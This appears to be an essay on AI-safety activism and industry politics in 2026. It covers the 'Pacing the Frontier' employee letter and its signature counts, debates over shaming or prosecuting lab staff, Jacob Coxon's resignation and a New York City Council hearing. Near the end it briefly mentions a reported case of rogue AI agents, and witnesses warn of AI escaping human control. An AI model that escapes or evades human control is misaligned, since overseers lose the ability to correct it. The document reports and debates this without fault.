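Elmore's defenders argued that others won't risk mild moral judgement until someone shows that harsh judgement is possible. Liron Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* includes a discussion with Elmore about shaming company staff. Shapira objects when she guesses at people's motives but credits her with widening the debate. A commenter cited the "radical flank effect", the idea that an extreme group makes moderates look more acceptable, but admitted they hadn't studied the evidence. Another doubted that abrasive condemnation had done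 much for animals, Elmore's former cause. The radical flank effect also requires the public to tell the groups apart, which is hard when they are called PauseAI and PauseAI US.

The sharpest disagreement was about punishment. Elmore has written that if a disaster persuades the world to stop AI, those responsible should face something like the Nuremberg trials, even if their work was legal at the time. A critic said she counted safety researchers among those responsible, and that this would end useful exchanges between the two sides, such as campaigners showing politicians a safety researcher's paper. A supporter of trials answered that societies use courts to avoid violence, and that existing laws against reckless endangerment might apply. Someone else thought almost all work done so far should go unpunished, because opponents with no way out fight harder.

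An employee who is thinking of quitting will care most about whether quitting would help. A threat to punish people for past work applies equally to those who leave and those who stay, and a former employee who describes what the company did may be giving evidence against themselves. Prosecutors often solve this problem by promising leniency to people who come forward. Campaigners who want trials could ask for the same. That would fit Elmore's offer to help people leave much better than a threat to everyone who ever worked at the company.

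## Company employees who call for a slowdown: the letter of July 2026

Employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, 17 days after protesters marched from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. The 1,134 signatories asked the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development, and they kept working at the companies. Six weeks later one of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic. In October he told New York City politicians that the companies were being extremely reckless.

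### What the signatories asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems do that research, they might improve faster than anyone can understand or control. The world may then need to "buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. So the signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

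They didn't describe the tools. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the companies want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that can verify a slowdown is happening and hold every company to the same rules. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

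The letter's vague wording let people sign who disagree about almost everything else, so a signature is not necessarily a vote for slowing AI now. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said that he and most signatories he knows mean a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's.

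### Who signed

The letter had 1,224 signatures within about a day and, according to Willison, 1,324 in early August. The best breakdown comes from a copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made on the first day. That evening, AI researcher Andrew Trask compared a slightly later count with staff numbers from LinkedIn. The blogger Zvi quoted Trask's estimates in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

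| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Share of all signatures | Estimated share of staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | no estimate |

The other companies included Microsoft, Amazon and two smaller ones, Thinking Machines and Inherent. Zvi noticed that nobody from Elon Musk's xAI had signed. The estimate for Google is the least reliable. Trask counted about 10,000 staff, far fewer than Google employs, but some of the signatories work in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, so the true share at Google DeepMind is probably lower.

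It is unknown how many signatories do safety work, because many gave only their employer or the title "member of technical staff". Joe Carlsmith, Evan Hubinger, Jan Leike, Neel Nanda and OpenAI's head of safety signed. People in other roles also signed, including the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, as well as recruiters, sales staff and at least five people who work on pre-training at OpenAI.

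Those five don't fit well into the arguments of 2022, when people disagreed about whether friendliness or disapproval would better persuade capabilities researchers to take the danger seriously. A pre-training engineer who signed in July 2026 already accepts that AI might soon develop too fast to control, and is employed to make it develop faster. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

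Worrying about AI no longer separates safety people from company people, if it ever did, but their jobs still do. Oliver Habryka, who thinks a person's standing should depend on their choice of career, has no reason to treat a pre-training engineer differently for signing the letter, since the engineer's work speeds up AI just as much as before. Someone who cares more about whether the engineer can be persuaded to change jobs should find the signature encouraging.

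The letter is poor evidence of what most company staff believe. More than 90% of Anthropic's employees had not signed it on the first day, and some of them may have been on holiday. An anonymous survey of everyone at these companies would be more useful than additional signatures.

### What the companies' support added

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its own research had pointed to the need for such tools, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter. OpenAI said that AI progress might one day become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

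This support made signing much safer than it had been in 2024, when every current OpenAI employee who signed "A Right to Warn" did so anonymously. Still, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories, withheld their names. Some of them work at Anthropic and OpenAI, so fear of an employer's disapproval is probably not the only reason.

The companies' support also matters in Washington, where an official who proposes a way to verify a slowdown can now quote two of the companies that would have to submit to it. If either company lobbies against every specific proposal, people can point to its endorsement.

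But outsiders learn less from an employee's signature when the boss has signed too. A reader of Zvi's article argued that letters from staff work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, when OpenAI employees demanded Altman's return. This reader expected a letter aimed at government to achieve little, and recalled that physicists who signed a letter against nuclear weapons had little say in the politics. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because officials often don't know which problems are important, and a credible public statement helps them justify acting.

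In August, Senator Bernie Sanders used the employees' letter to support a demand of his own. He wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and told them to pause AI development, citing "the top scientists at the companies you lead", who he said had called for a "pause button". The signatories had asked for much less than Sanders did. He also quoted the companies' earlier promises to stop, including one that Anthropic made in 2023 and dropped in February. Zvi reproduced Sanders's letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

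### Whether signing costs anything

Many people in the safety communities were delighted. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that such strong agreement among bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the letter read almost like "a call for help". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, became more optimistic about how the world would handle advanced AI, largely because of the letter. Protesters outside an office can't make the same impression because they haven't seen the unreleased models and don't earn money from them.

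Critics thought the letter was an easy way for the signatories to look responsible. The AI Daily Brief listed the main complaints, including that the signatories were naive about China and were seeking rules that would favour the established companies. Critics also objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could in theory stop themselves.

In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) replied to critics who saw hidden motives behind the statement. O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, signed because he agreed with it, and he believes everyone he knows who signed was sincere. He suspects the critics are partly afraid, because it would be disturbing if the people building AI really thought things were this serious. He may well be right about his colleagues, but sincere people can still benefit from a policy, and a slowdown that applied to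 everyone equally could keep today's leading companies ahead.

A better answer to the complaint that the companies could stop by themselves is that rivals who agree to develop products more slowly may break competition law, a problem Penington mentioned. Samuel Hammond, a policy writer, proposed a legal exemption so that the companies could share safety practices and enforce coordinated delays. The legal risk explains why the companies need the government if they want to slow down together, but not why one company can't slow down alone. Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face that month had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

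Amodei could sign "Pacing the Frontier" without making the conditional promise to pause that the marchers of 11 July had demanded. The signatories asked for tools but didn't say when anyone should use them, and none of them promised to do anything once the tools exist.

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the letter clause by clause. The letter opens by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares called that an odd summary of a dispute between experts who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and experts who put it above 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he wrote, someone would close it immediately. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could restrain AI systems rapidly improving themselves. He would have written that the world may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates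 out of control". He was still glad that the letter existed and thought its request for help was clear.

Zvi preferred Soares's sentence but thought many people would not have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it. Some signatories would probably have accepted it. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%. He said he would have given avoiding catastrophe as the reason to act, ahead of realising AI's potential.

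People on LessWrong had already argued about how much company staff should say in public. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau asked employees who would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence to say so publicly, and to explain that a saner world would not be building it yet. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind said he would be shocked if more than 50 company employees publicly asked for everyone, including themselves, to be shut down. He also feared that senior managers would start to see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them. His opponent thought that even 12 respected people at one company could make such views easier to express there.

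"Pacing the Frontier" got more than 20 times as many signatures as the DeepMind researcher's limit, but it made a much milder request. His other worry didn't apply, because senior managers signed it too. Its success therefore doesn't show that employees can safely ask for a ban. It does make the next step easier, because employees who say that AI may need to slow down are now agreeing with senior managers.

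### Calls to stop work

Holly Elmore and Joe Rogero had been telling people not to work at these companies long before the letter. In August, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a new reason. He didn't think it was rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier AI company at that moment. He thought the situation was so dangerous that stopping made sense even for one person or company, and that whoever stopped would make it easier for others to follow. He therefore rejected many people's description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by continuing whatever the others do. He added that laws and treaties would be better but might take years.

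Irving assumes that stopping changes what a rival does, whereas in Katja Grace's game it doesn't. Irving's assumption is more plausible for a company, or for a hundred engineers who leave on the same day, than for one engineer, whose employer can hire a replacement.

Employees could set the same kind of condition as the marchers. A group of pre-training staff could sign a private promise to stop work once, say, 200 colleagues at several companies had also signed. Nobody would have to be the first to stop, and the number of signatures would show how many people were willing to give something up. The promise would be harder to organise than a petition, and employers would be unlikely to help draft it.

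Zvi didn't yet agree with Irving, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier. He said he would not be okay helping to resume capabilities work at OpenAI without much stronger assurances than the company had given in public. He had urged company staff who hadn't signed the letter to consider doing so, and to keep organising, because they would probably lose leverage over time.

The signatories expect AI to take over much of the research soon, which is a good argument against waiting. A company has to care if researchers it needs threaten to leave, but someone who plans to stay and raise the alarm at the decisive moment may find that the company can manage without them by then.

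### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. The post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted it.

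The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarizes Coxon's argument. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. In his account, researchers see the dangers clearly and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He didn't think private companies should make that decision alone, and he was leaving the industry.

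He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value. This is a strong reply to people who think warnings about superintelligence are advertising, but signatories who keep their shares cannot make it.

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. According to NDTV, he thought the risk from present models was low but worried about what they might lead to if AI began to improve itself. Fortune (2026) noted that most earlier public resignations had been aimed at OpenAI, and that a second current Anthropic employee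 had confirmed some of what Coxon said.

Coxon and Hubinger made each other more believable. Coxon had given up money and could speak freely, but Anthropic might have dismissed him as a disappointed former employee. Hubinger still managed people there and had no grudge. Neither revealed much that LessWrong readers didn't know, since Carlsmith had published a similar estimate before he joined the company. But most people who saw Coxon's post had probably never read Carlsmith.

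Hubinger's position looked worse than Coxon's to some outsiders. The writer Cal Newport was more shocked by the replies from staff who were staying than by the resignation, and titled his essay *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. "Threatened" is unfair to a man whose job is to find out how alignment fails, but Newport's reaction is easy to understand. People in the safety communities are familiar with the usual defence that someone else would build the technology anyway, but those hearing it for the first time may find it no more persuasive than they would from an arms dealer.

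Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei, Altman and Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down, and Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies. Coxon's resignation may have hurried them, but they were also under pressure from lawmakers. On 4 September, before he resigned, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had called on the companies, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. The lawmakers wanted the companies to work this out among themselves, whereas the July signatories had turned to the government. John Schulman, the first name on the July list, had wanted both, and hoped the companies would start designing such arrangements voluntarily before the government got involved.

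### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October, Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, testified to the New York City Council. Coxon said that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. Kokotajlo asked the companies to be more open and to slow down. When a council member asked about competition with China, Turner replied that the United States was also building "our own adversary here at home", meaning AI that doesn't share its makers' aims.

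Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent staff too. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, and that Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena. Companies have reasons to prefer one national rule to many local ones, and Google's witness asked for a federal framework. But Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed a request for government help ten weeks earlier, and it counts against them that they had to be threatened before they would answer a government's questions.

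The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to estimate the probability of the worst catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin called the answer "flippant at best". The number does matter, because a company that can't estimate a risk can't show that it has reduced it. More usefully, Dwyer went on to say that OpenAI shouldn't train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. This standard is stricter than anything in the July letter, and employees could say so if they see OpenAI fall short of it.

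The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue AI agents. If this is true, OpenAI's staff can sign a statement that AI may escape human control, but may lose their jobs for sharing details of a case in which it did. Dugan writes in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that when council members asked about the report, Dwyer said she had not been involved and didn't know whether that was why the researchers were fired, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation.

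By then, the signatories had got little of what they asked for at the national level. Dugan wrote that the US government had dismissed calls for global governance. Donald Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax", and in late September he signed an agreement with the companies that consists of voluntary steps and largely leaves them to police themselves.

The city council was considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. The money could help an employee who loses a salary and unvested shares by speaking out. It would not have helped Coxon, whose main complaint was about a race that no law forbids.
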